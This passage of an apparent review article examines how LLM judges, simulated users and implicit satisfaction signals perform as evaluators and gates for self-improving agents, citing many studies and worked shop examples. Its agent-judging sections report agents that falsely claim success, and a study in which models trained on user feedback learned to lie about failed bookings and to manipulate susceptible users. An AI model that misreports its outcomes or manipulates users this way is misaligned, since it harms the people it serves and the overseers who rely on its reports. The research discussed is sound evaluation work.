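The policy-aware judge did better than the simulated shopper. In the main set, 40.2% of all conversations had failed, compared with 20.0% of those the judge accepted and 32.7% of those the shopper accepted. Overall, the shopper's scores were no better than chance at separating successes from failures.

Bodhwani and colleagues used the same models as judges and as shoppers, so a stronger model does not explain this difference. On the panel's 150 transcripts, 47.6% of the conversations that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted as a policy-aware judge had failed, compared with 59.5% of those it accepted as the shopper. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 50.9% and 59.5%. Being better at the tasks did not necessarily make a model a better judge either. GPT-5.4 was the weakest agent among the three judges that also attempted the tasks, but it tied for best at ranking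 the agents.

The researchers conclude that access to evidence determines how reliable an evaluator is. Their comparison can't fully establish this, because the two roles also had different instructions. A shopper told to look for unresolved tasks might have caught a few more failures, even without the tool calls.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate websites. A language model played a user with a detailed personal profile, made a request, and afterwards judged whether the agent had done it. The researchers then showed the simulated user what had actually changed on the site and asked again. Of 800 failed attempts at tasks such as ordering food or sending an email, the simulated user judged 56% done at first, but only 27% after seeing the state of the site. The model and the request were the same both times, so the new evidence probably explains the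 drop.

Some of the remaining 27% may not be mistakes. In 138 of a narrower group of 343 attempts that had lost points, the agent stopped where the user had asked it to, for instance to leave a draft for review, but the automatic check still counted these as failures. Among the other 205, agents that misreported the outcome received higher satisfaction scores than the rest (3.47 versus 3.13 out of 5).

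A judge can also see an agent's actions without checking their result. The policy-aware judge could read every tool call in the T-shirt conversation and gave the agent 7 out of 7. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines cases like this, in which an agent reports success but the system's records show otherwise. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, such false reports made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly declare when they finish. LLM judges that read an agent's full record tended to treat confident wording as evidence of completion. They made a similar mistake with long sequences of actions, even when the agent had only looked things up and changed nothing.

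This may be why the policy-aware judge's performance varied so much between samples. Based on the reported counts, it accepted about 53% of successful conversations in the main set and 52% in the panel's transcripts. But when the agents changed, the share of failed conversations it accepted rose from about 20% to 35%, lowering its specificity from about 0.80 to 0.65. Error rates measured on the main set would therefore have been wrong for the panel's transcripts. For the refund agent, querying the payment ledger would be safer than having a better judge read the same transcript.

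### Good rankings and unreliable close calls

Despite these errors, the policy-aware judge ranked whole agents well. The Spearman correlation between its average scores and the agents' true success rates was 0.94 across the 25 configurations, and 0.93 with GPT-5.4 simulating the customers. Averaging over many conversations cancels some of the errors, and the agents differed widely, with success rates from 28% to 87%.

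The simulated shopper usually preferred the better agent when success rates differed by at least ten percentage points. It misranked about 10% of these pairs, compared with 0.9% for the policy-aware judge. Among these models, the more capable ones also tended to be more pleasant. That link was weaker in the experiment with twelve versions of one agent, because the step limit broke the agent's work without making its messages less pleasant. The correlation between the shopper's scores and true success in that experiment was only 0.35.

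A team choosing between two good versions of an agent needs the judge to detect small differences, and the judge was much worse at this. Bodhwani and colleagues looked at the 87 pairs of agents whose success rates differed by less than ten points. The judge ranked the worse agent higher in 27 of them, or 31%. For pairs within five points of each other, the error rate was 45%. None of the four judges' rankings of the best 11 agents correlated significantly with the true ranking.

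These figures are uncertain too. After allowing for the same agents appearing in many pairs, the 95% interval for the 31% runs from 11.6% to 50.0%. The success rates themselves have standard errors of about three to six points, so for some pairs it isn't clear which agent was better. Part of the judge's apparent error must come from this noise. The judge might be somewhat better at close calls than it seems, but finding out would take many more tasks per agent.

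Choosing the worse of two near-equal agents lowers success by less than ten points, by definition. But a nightly loop mostly compares small rewrites of the same instructions, so nearly all its choices may be between near-equal agents.

Judges also favoured agents from their own model family. Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents 0.75 points out of 7 higher than GPT-5.5 did, after subtracting the difference in how the two judges scored other agents. This had little effect on the overall ranking, but it could lift an agent's score above a fixed acceptance threshold.

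### Failed repairs and the option to abstain

Bodhwani and colleagues tried several ways to improve the gate, including using the human ratings to adjust its scores for the customer's personality. This raised the ranking correlation from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to fit the adjustment. When they left out one personality at a time and tested the adjustment on it, the correlation fell to 0.68, below the original 0.71.

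Averaging four judges did not help. On the near-equal pairs, the average made 27 errors out of 87, as many as the main judge alone. The judges tended to rank the same pairs in the wrong order, so their mistakes did not cancel out. None of the 21 inexpensive signals tested did better than the best single judge.

Checking whether a conversation ended normally is simpler than using an LLM judge and takes almost no effort, but it would have missed 96.5% of the failed conversations in the main set. Among the twelve versions, the check tracked success slightly better than the judge did (a correlation of 0.87 against 0.80) because the crippled versions were mostly cut off in the middle of a task. The check is still worth running as an alarm for broken software.

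Letting the gate abstain did reduce the error. The gate made no choice when sampling noise could have produced the difference between two agents' scores. The error rate on the pairs it still ranked fell to 14.8%, but it ranked only 31% to 49% of the near-equal pairs. At 31%, that would be about four errors in 27 decisions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

For the shop, abstaining would mean keeping the current instructions when a rewrite's advantage is too small to trust. The agent would improve more slowly, and the shop could collect more conversations or check outcomes directly for the undecided rewrites. Bodhwani and colleagues similarly recommend auditing the gate periodically against verified outcomes to find where it is reliable, and using it only there.

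### Would real customers notice more?

The *GAUGE* audit used simulated customers. Real customers, who have money at stake, might complain more openly when something goes wrong, which would make satisfaction a better guide to success.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Each person received a customer's instructions, talked to the agent and then reported whether it had completed the task. When GPT-4o played the customer, about 49% of its messages contained polite wording, compared with 15% of people's. Simulated customers also volunteered more information and complained less, and the agent looked more successful with most general-purpose models as customers than it did with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which used 18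 retail tasks of varying difficulty, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

Yet the people's verdicts were hardly more closely related to the outcome check. The association was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.168 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). People reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and rated 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of that 33% were probably correct refusals, because most conversations in which people said policy had prevented success passed the check.

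These people were still playing a role, so they had less reason than a real customer to look closely. The outcome check can also wrongly reject a valid solution that leaves the database in an unexpected state, and later reviews found errors in some τ-bench tasks. Random errors in the check would make any satisfaction signal look less informative than it is. But they can't explain the whole *GAUGE* result, because the policy-aware judge's scores were clearly related to the same kind of check.

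### Detecting dissatisfaction in users' words

So far, the audits have used ratings that people or models gave when asked. A deployed agent usually has to infer satisfaction from what users write next, which adds another source of error.

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested how well a program can make this inference. They used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. The program had to identify which of 824 user messages came right after such an answer, as 17.8% of them did.

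The researchers scored each method by its average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying answer, averaged over different cut-offs. Flagging at random would score 17.8%. The best method that read only the user's message, a small language model trained on the task, scored 33.1%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% without any training on these conversations. At a precision of one in three, about 60 of every 90 flagged messages would be false alarms.

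The same small model scored 32.0% when it read only the assistant's preceding answer, without the user's reply. That is within about one point of its score with the reply, a difference well within the variation between test runs, so the reply may have added almost nothing for that model. The reply was more useful to GPT-5.1, which scored only 20.3% from the assistant's answer alone.

Dissatisfaction often showed up as a change from the user's previous message. One user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop, then followed up with "SHORTER". Other dissatisfied users repeated a request, such as one who asked for "10 more" ideas and then "5 more". But a satisfied user may change the subject abruptly. One pasted a line of code after an explanation of how to write a search function, and GPT-5.1 misclassified this as dissatisfaction when given both messages.

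These cues may not carry over to other languages. Comparing a message with the previous one did not help in Polish, Spanish or Japanese, although those samples were small (the Spanish one had 29 messages). The method also needs a next message, so it can't detect a dissatisfied user who leaves without replying.

A fall in the number of messages is ambiguous for the same reason. It can mean that an agent needs less correction or that users are giving up earlier. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared coding agents in real use and found that people sent 32% fewer messages to one based on GPT-5. They were also less satisfied with it than with one based on Claude Sonnet 4, so the researchers concluded that people were giving up earlier.

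### Is feedback in conversations too noisy to use?

Liu and colleagues labelled user feedback in 109 chatbot conversations and tested whether a model could find it automatically. Two human labellers agreed fairly well about which messages contained feedback (kappa 0.70). GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. A signal that misses most feedback is a poor starting point for learning, though newer models may do better.

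Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints could improve answers. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that users had criticised, either using the criticism or from scratch. A reward model given the criticism scored the feedback-based version higher only 48% of the time, and one not given it did so 19% of the time. Compared with training smaller models on the answers written from scratch, training them on the feedback-based answers raised scores in three of four tests on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but lowered them in all four on the harder WildBench. They describe the feedback as noisy.

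Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that much of the fault lies with the evaluators. They selected cases in which the answer written with feedback fixed the user's problem and the answer written without it did not, so a good judge should always prefer the fixed answer. When the researchers had planted the error themselves, their LLM judge preferred the fixed answer in 80.9% of cases for the smaller rewriting model, but only 54.6% for the larger one. With feedback from real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34% respectively.

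The results for planted errors are more convincing, because the automatic test of whether an answer was fixed agreed well with human labellers on planted errors but poorly on real conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model was less accurate as a judge on problems it could not fix without feedback (72.2%, against 87.7% on the others). User feedback is most valuable on those problems, so an LLM judge may underestimate its benefit. This doesn't establish how much of the noise that Liu and colleagues found came from the judging.

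### Mouse movements and gaze

Users also reveal preferences without writing anything. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) paid online workers to ask language models about topics they knew a little about. After quality checks, 59 workers remained. While they read the answers, a website recorded their mouse position and used their webcam to estimate where they were looking. In 695 comparisons, a worker saw two answers side by side and chose one.

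Reward models given only the text predicted the choice about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that used mouse movements, gaze and text length reached 64%. Accuracy fell to 63% without gaze and 61% without mouse movements, so mouse movements were more useful than gaze. People have to scroll to finish a long answer, and they tended to read further when they liked what they were reading.

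The 64% accuracy is probably an overestimate. The researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons later used for testing. Before this selection, the model's accuracy was 61%. Also, 27 workers did 80% of the tasks, so the model may have learned their habits and might do worse with new users.

More accurate preference predictions did not always lead to better training. When the researchers trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, the predictor without gaze improved their answers most, by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale. The predictor with gaze was slightly more accurate but improved the answers by only 0.19 points, and the text-only predictor improved them by 0.12. An LLM judge scored these answers, and humans checked only 30 prompts for one of the models.

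Most importantly, the study measured preference rather than correctness. The workers were reading about unfamiliar topics, and the researchers expected them to notice few errors. A worker might carefully read a fluent but false answer to the end and prefer it, and a model that perfectly predicted preference from mouse movements would then rate the false answer higher.

### Misreading the user and trusting a mistaken user

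An evaluator based on implicit signals can fail in two ways. It may misread the user, for example by taking a change of subject for annoyance. It may also read the user correctly when the user is wrong, as with the jacket customer, whose thanks were sincere. The studies by Saito and Chang measure the first error by comparing a prediction with the user's own verdict. The *GAUGE* panel and the study by Zhou and colleagues measure the second by comparing a person's verdict with the outcome.

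Youden's *J* shows how the two combine. Let *J*(user) be the share of users who are satisfied when the work is correct, minus the share who are satisfied when it is wrong. Let *J*(reader) be the share of satisfied users whom the evaluator reads as satisfied, minus the share of dissatisfied users whom it reads that way. If the evaluator's misreadings depend only on whether the user is satisfied, then

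*J*(overall) = *J*(reader) × *J*(user)

Suppose 90% of the shop's customers are satisfied after a correct refund and 70% after a failed one, because most failures aren't visible to them yet. Then *J*(user) is 0.2. If the evaluator correctly classifies 80% of satisfied customers and 80% of dissatisfied ones, *J*(reader) is 0.6. The right-hand column shows the results if the shop displays the payment status in the chat and satisfaction after failed refunds drops to 10%.

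| | Payment status not shown (*J*(user) = 0.2) | Payment status shown (*J*(user) = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Current reader (*J*(reader) = 0.6) | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Perfect reader (*J*(reader) = 1) | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In this example, showing customers the outcome helps more than reading their satisfaction perfectly. If *J*(user) is close to zero, as it was for the *GAUGE* panel, reading satisfaction more accurately cannot make the signal track correctness. For a task such as choosing the tone of a birthday message, the user's verdict is nearly the whole outcome, so reading it more accurately is the improvement that matters.

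*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a system that analyses professional developers' replies to a coding assistant. An LLM judge records both the evaluation the developer expressed and whether that evaluation was objectively fair. The judge is supposed to mark ambiguous reactions as neutral, since a wrong label could do more harm than a missing one. Because fairness is labelled separately, the system need not treat every complaint as a fault or all praise as proof of good work. But an LLM judge decides what is fair, so the fairness label needs its own audit, preferably against evidence such as whether the code passes its tests.

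## Audits of whether an evaluator picks the better candidate

Some papers on self-improving agents now report how closely their LLM judge agrees with human labels, usually by pooling its verdicts on many different tasks. But a gate often depends on the judge's narrower ability to pick the best of several candidates for the same task.

### How agent papers validate their judges

Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, train an agent to operate Android phones by reinforcement learning, with an LLM judge's verdict on each attempt as the reward. They first compared the judge with human labels on 296 attempts, 147 in English and 149 in Chinese. It reached an F1 score of 0.91 in English and 0.85 in Chinese. F1 combines precision (the share of passed attempts that truly succeeded) with sensitivity:

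F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

In English, the judge clearly tracked success, with a precision of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 0.90. A version that saw only the final state of the phone scored 0.78. Based on the reported rates, a judge that passed every English attempt would have scored about 0.75.

The figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers tried nine judge set-ups and picked the best for each language using the same labels. A bigger problem is that precision depends on how often the agent succeeds. About 60% of the labelled English attempts seem to have been successes, but the researchers chose training tasks on which the agent rarely succeeded. The reported rates suggest that the English judge's specificity was also about 0.90. If the agent succeeded in 10 of 100 attempts, the judge would therefore pass 9 of the 10 successes and 9 of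 the 90 failures. Half the rewards would then go to failed attempts, although the judge's error rates hadn't changed.

The paper also doesn't report how well the judge distinguishes between attempts at the same task. The agent needs those distinctions to learn what to do differently. The paper doesn't report a new comparison with human labels after training either.

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measures whether personal assistants do better on later tasks when they can use what they saved from earlier ones. An LLM judge scores the open-ended answers from 0 to 1. Two of the researchers scored 48 answers without seeing the judge's scores or which system had produced each answer. The judge was within 0.25 of their average for 68.8% of the answers and within 0.5 for 91.7%, so it was off by more than half the scale on four answers. The two researchers gave identical scores to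 83.3% of the answers.

Xue and colleagues call this agreement "useful but imperfect", which seems fair for a benchmark that averages many scores, but it would be weak evidence for using the judge as a gate. Saved experience raised the average task score by 0.13 to 0.20 for the models they highlight, and their improved assistant added another 0.02. A judge that is often wrong by more than 0.25 on a single answer can't reliably choose between two answers that differ by so little.

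### Agreement between tasks and within a task

Landesberg tested whether an evaluator picks the best of several answers to the same prompt. The study took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from versions of Llama, and had GPT-5 score every answer from 0 to 100. The correlation between these scores and stored reference scores was 0.47 over all 20,000 answers, which many teams would consider acceptable, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

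The two can differ. For example, suppose the shop's agent drafts two replies to a simple refund request and two to a complicated one.

| Request | Reply | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | A | 9 | 8 |
| Simple | B | 8 | 9 |
| Complicated | A | 3 | 2 |
| Complicated | B | 2 | 3 |

The overall correlation is 0.95 because the judge correctly gives higher scores to replies to the simple request. However, both times it scores the worse reply above the better one. The shop could use these scores to find which requests its agent handles badly, but using them to choose replies would be worse than choosing at random.

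To separate the two kinds of agreement, we write each judge score *S* as the average for its prompt plus a deviation *s*, and each reference score *O* as its prompt's average plus a deviation *o*. Deviations average zero within every prompt, so the cross terms vanish:

Cov(S, O) = Cov(prompt averages) + Cov(s, o)

In the example, the prompt averages are 3 points above or below the overall mean on both scales, which contributes 9 to the covariance. The deviations from those averages are half a point, in opposite directions on the two scales, and contribute −0.25. Each scale has a variance of 9.25, so the correlation is 8.75/9.25, or 0.95.

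Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the general formula:

r(overall) = r(between) × √(b_S × b_O) + r(within) × √(w_S × w_O)

Here *b* is the share of a score's variance between prompts and *w* is the share within them. In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts. The overall correlation of 0.47 splits into about 0.41 from differences between prompts and 0.06 from differences among answers to the same prompt. A judge that couldn't choose among answers to the same prompt could still have scored 0.41, and one that ranked them perfectly would have reached only about 0.63 with everything else unchanged.

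### Recovery and top-1 accuracy

Landesberg recommends reporting two measures of the choice itself. Top-1 accuracy is the probability that the judge's highest-scoring candidate is also the best one according to the reference:

top-1 accuracy = P(candidate with highest *S* = candidate with highest *O*)

If several candidates share the highest judge score, the gate picks one of them at random. Top-1 accuracy treats a near miss and a terrible choice alike, so a second measure, the recovery rate, takes account of how much quality the choice gained:

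recovery = (O_judge − O_random) / (O_best − O_random)

Recovery is the gain in average reference score from random picks to the judge's picks, as a share of the gain from random picks to the best available candidates. It is 0% for a judge no better than chance and 100% for a perfect one. GPT-5's top-1 accuracy was 31.6%, compared with about 25% for random choice among four candidates. Its recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% interval from 18.9% to 23.3%.

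If quality and scores are normally distributed with equal spread and there are no ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, ρ. A candidate's expected quality is then ρ times its score. The highest score is on average as far above the mean as the highest quality, so the selected candidate achieves a fraction ρ of the possible gain. The model predicts a recovery of 27%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and departures from the normal model.

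The study doesn't say who or what produced its reference scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes an earlier benchmark with the same kinds of answers that used GPT-5 as its reference. The study's reference scores may therefore also come from a model, possibly the one that acted as judge. If so, the 21.0% measures agreement with another set of model scores and could be quite different with careful human labels.

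A test on 512 mathematics problems avoids this difficulty because the answers are objectively right or wrong. The overall correlation was 0.38, the correlation within a problem was 0.30, and recovery was about 30%. The gap between the correlations was smaller, as expected from the formula, because only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems.

Other judges did much better than GPT-5 had done, at least on a sample of 500 of the chat prompts.

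| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is also the model Beechey and colleagues used to judge phone tasks. Its low recovery on chat answers doesn't carry over to phone tasks, where success is easier to define, but its F1 score on those tasks doesn't establish that it can choose among attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered more than GPT-4.1-mini despite a lower within-prompt correlation, so measuring recovery directly is better than inferring it.

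Landesberg suggests that selecting among four candidates becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. This is only a rough guide. In the same analysis, Landesberg puts the correlation needed for 25% recovery at 0.17, but the main judge had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21.0%.

### Ties and direct comparison

GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had equal scores, and at least two answers tied for the highest score 99% of the time. When the scores in a pair differed, the higher-scored answer was the better one 67.6% of the time. Counting each tie as half right lowers this to 55.2%, not far from chance.

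One remedy is to show the judge two answers together and ask which is better. Landesberg did this for 7,000 pairs that GPT-5 had already scored separately.

| Method | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score when it scored them separately, although the reference preferred one. Direct comparison chose an answer in nearly all of them and was right 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could evidently detect differences that its scores did not reflect. The sample included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which raises both recovery figures, but both methods were tested on the same pairs.

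Comparing answers lost its advantage over scoring them separately when the judge had to choose among four answers by comparing every pair. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons, which used more than twice as many tokens. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons. These samples are small, and the gap between 79.8% here and 21.0% in the main test suggests that recovery depends heavily on the set-up. Even so, a judge that does well with pairs may not do well when choosing among four answers.

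Repeated scoring is another way to break ties. Averaging five scores per answer reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so many of the broken ties must have gone to the wrong answer. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), a benchmark of judges that choose among several responses, reports the worst, average and best results over all the tied responses. If three responses share the top score and two are correct, the results are 0, 2/3 and 1. A wide range means that the result depends heavily on how ties are broken.

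Recalibrating the scores usually doesn't help the gate pick a better candidate, because the statistical methods that correct an average pass rate mostly leave the candidates in the same order. In Landesberg's test on five judges, order-preserving calibration raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery essentially unchanged.

The size of the judge's lead is also a poor guide to which choices a person should check. Sending the prompts with the narrowest leads to the reference was no better than sending random ones, partly because nearly all the leads were zero. Asking the judge for a range around each score and sending the prompts with the widest ranges worked somewhat better. When a quarter of the prompts could be sent, this method achieved 26% of the gain over random selection that perfect selection would have achieved.

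### A test against fixed ground truth: table recognition

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, studied a loop in which a judge both criticises the work and selects the result. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite first converts a picture of a table into HTML. The same model, acting as judge, compares that version with the picture, scores it from 0 to 100 and lists errors. The generator then tries again using the list, and the loop repeats until there are eight versions.

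Neither role has access to the correct table. Kim used that table afterwards to calculate TEDS, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that compares structure and content. The figures below are changes in average TEDS from the first version, for 476 financial tables from FinTabNet and 272 more varied ones from OmniDocBench.

| Version kept | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Judge's favourite, earliest if tied | −0.0062 | +0.0072 |
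| Judge's favourite, random if tied | −0.0138 | +0.0056 |
| Random | −0.0143 | +0.0026 |
| Last | −0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Best available | +0.0186 | +0.0260 |

Both datasets contained better versions than the first, but on FinTabNet the judge's choices were worse than keeping the first. Measured against random choice, as in Landesberg's formula, the judge with the "earliest if tied" rule recovered 24.5% on FinTabNet and 19.4% on OmniDocBench. Measured against keeping the first version, it recovered −33.2% on FinTabNet and 27.7% on OmniDocBench. The random baseline therefore makes the judge look mildly useful on FinTabNet, where using it did harm. A gate that rejects a candidate normally keeps the version it already has, so recovery should be measured against keeping the first version.

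The judge may have contributed little even to the advantage over random choice on FinTabNet. Quality tended to decline from one version to the next, so choosing the earliest of the tied versions tended to help whether or not the judge's scores tracked quality. Breaking ties at random eliminated the advantage.

Kim tried several remedies. Rescoring the versions of 75 FinTabNet tables with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 produced fewer ties, but each model's top-scoring versions were also worse on average than the first versions. Comparing versions directly did worse than choosing at random on FinTabNet. When the original judge scored the same versions three times, the same set of versions scored highest each time for only 41% of tables.

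A stricter acceptance rule, which replaced the current version only if a later one scored at least 20 points higher, had mixed results. On OmniDocBench it changed 27 tables and raised average TEDS by 0.0116, the best result of any judge-based rule on that benchmark. On FinTabNet it changed 12 tables, with no clear effect, and margins of 60 or more accepted no later versions. Kim picked the 20-point margin after seeing the results, so the gain needs confirming on new tables.

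The judge's criticism wasn't the main cause of the decline on FinTabNet. When Kim repeated the loop on 99 tables with only a general request to improve, the average loss was the same. Evidently, asking a model to improve work that is already good can damage it. In a separate test without criticism, an instruction to preserve the existing structure cut the share of FinTabNet tables that lost more than 0.10 from 3.6% to 0.8%, but it didn't clearly improve the average.

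Some of the apparent damage reflects a difference in conventions between the judge and the dataset. The judge often flagged a section label in an ordinary cell, and the generator then turned it into a heading across the whole table, which the dataset counts as wrong but a human reader might not mind. Kim did no human evaluation, so the study measures agreement with the benchmark, not how useful the tables are to people.

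The result also depended on the generator. In a check on 100 tables with the same judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced poor first versions. The loop raised its average by about 0.09, and judge selection beat random choice. The loop lowered the average by about 0.06 for Kimi K2.6, whose first versions were the best of the six generators. This fits the theoretical result that selection helps more when candidates differ more in quality. Kim limits the conclusions to judges without a reference answer and excludes tasks that can be checked directly, such as code with unit tests.

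### Testing the decision the gate will make

These studies support audits that collect several candidates for the same task, label all of them, and run the actual gate on them. An audit that labels only one output per task can't test whether the gate would have chosen a better one.

Suppose the shop wants a judge to choose among four ways of handling each refund, one from the current instructions and three from proposed rewrites. The shop runs all four on 100 requests in a test copy of the payment system, where a labeller can check every result.

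| Choice for each request | Correct refunds out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random candidate | 60 |
| Current instructions | 68 |
| Judge's pick | 66 |
| A correct candidate, if there is one | 90 |

Recovery is (66 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 20%, relative to random choice, and (66 − 68)/(90 − 68), or −9%, relative to the current instructions. The shop should keep its current instructions, though with only 100 requests a difference of two refunds could easily be due to chance. The four results for each request aren't independent, so the shop should calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole requests, as Landesberg does with prompts.

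The candidates must be as similar to one another as those the gate will compare. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other four. A small pilot was closer to normal use because it took all four answers from a single model. Its overall correlation was 0.70 and its recovery was 2.2%, but it covered only 24 prompts and used GPT-5.2 as the reference.

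A judge that gets many single conversations wrong can still rank whole versions of an agent well if they aren't nearly equal, as in the *GAUGE* audit, so a gate that chooses between versions needs a different test. Landesberg and Narayan propose labelling a small sample from every version and checking whether the judge's calibrated scores are too high or too low on average. In their benchmark, the calibration worked for three ordinary versions but overrated a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31. The shop would also want to know how often its gate picks the version with more correct refunds, which requires verified results for many pairs of versions on the same requests.

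These audits test only a single step of selection. Landesberg explicitly leaves out repeated optimisation. Kim's loop ran for eight versions, but Kim simulated the acceptance rules on stored outputs, so accepting a version never changed what the generator produced next. In the shop's nightly loop, each accepted version would change later outputs, so a recovery rate measured tonight may not hold after a month of rewrites.

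## Experiments in which an agent learns from the signal

To see what repeated selection does to an agent, researchers have to run the loop. Gao and colleagues did this with reward models, and besides their best-of-*n* curve they fitted one for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The true score again rises to a peak and then falls. A penalty for drifting from the original model had much the same effect on the true score as stopping the training earlier.

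*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) replaced the reward model with simulated users. The models learned to mislead users to get better ratings. In a booking task, for example, a model told users that a failed booking had gone through. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Filtering the training data with an LLM judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

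### A small model trained every night

Kongsilp followed the loop for much longer, in 127 runs of up to a year. The agent was a language model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. In most runs it worked in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it had 15 steps to find and buy what a user had asked for. WebShop scores each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the request. Kongsilp regularly tested the agent on 50 tasks kept out of its training and multiplied the average score by 100. Untrained agents scored about 13.

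The runs differed mainly in which evaluator chose the day's lessons. One evaluator used the true outcome, passing any attempt that scored at least 0.5. Another used the type of reaction the simulated user had chosen to give, which is equivalent to interpreting every reaction correctly. In other runs the agent judged its own attempts, with or without seeing the user's words. Kongsilp also built three versions of a "reader", a separate small model that is given the request and the user's reaction but never the agent's work. The reader is fixed during a run, so the agent's training can't alter it.

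| Evaluator | Simulated user | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain or realistic | 62.0 to 63.2 |
| User's stated verdict | Plain | 41.6 |
| Agent's own judgement | Plain | 27.0 |
| Agent's own judgement, with the user's words | Plain or realistic | 15 to 23 |
| Reader, version 1 | Plain | 39.7 |
| Reader, version 2 | Realistic | 22.5 |
| Reader, version 3 | Realistic | 45.1 |
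| None (no learning) | Plain | 14.2 |

The plain user uses one kind of sentence for each outcome and stays silent a fifth of the time. The realistic user also gives vague replies, moves on without comment or politely gives up. The second and third readers faced this harder user, so their results in the table aren't directly comparable with the first reader's. Most averages cover five runs, and for some averages the runs differ widely.

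Agents that judged their own work improved quickly and then got worse. By day 7 they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, but by day 14 every run had fallen below its day-7 score. Kongsilp then ran the version with the user's words five more times, for a year each. These runs peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, while a single run trained on true outcomes ended at 61. Agents with four designs for the added weights all declined in the same way within two weeks. The evaluator may not explain the whole gap, because with every evaluator except the true outcome, the agent also retried rejected attempts and learned from the comparison. Kongsilp didn't test the effect of those retries separately.

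The agents were mostly learning to press the "Buy Now" button. Untrained agents bought something in only 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, they bought something in 99%, typically in three steps, but their purchases matched the requests no better than before. Learning such a narrow skill may take few lessons, which could explain the results with the user's stated verdict. It produced between zero and seven lessons per run, none of them failures, and three of the five runs still reached 54 or more. The other two stayed at 14 and 19.

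### Collapse after polite thanks

The second reader learned from a larger model's labels on conversations unrelated to shopping. Kongsilp set the reader's confidence threshold so that it would accept at most 3% of the reactions that the larger model had labelled negative, and it accepted 2.9% of such reactions in held-out data. Kongsilp also rebuilt the reader nine times, each time leaving out one type of task. The error rate on the missing type ranged from 0.5% to 8.1% and was highest for booking and ordering, the type closest to shopping.

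In WebShop, three of the five runs with this reader collapsed. In one case, a user asked for size 6.5 loafers under $60, and the agent bought nothing. The user replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this the top score with a confidence of 0.92, so the agent learned from the failed attempt. In each collapsed run, the agent learned from between one and three such attempts on the first night. Scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two runs reached 55 and 57.

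A low error rate could do this much damage because failures were common and accepted lessons were rare. Suppose 24 of the day's 30 attempts fail. If the reader misclassifies 5% of the reactions to them as approval, that is about one false lesson a night, and no reader passed more than six attempts on the first night. Long attempts also counted for more in training, so a failure that used all 15 steps had about five times the weight of a three-step purchase. Once an agent collapses, almost all its attempts fail, so the reader has little else to accept. Kongsilp tried giving every attempt equal weight and waiting for five new lessons before training, but two of five runs still collapsed.

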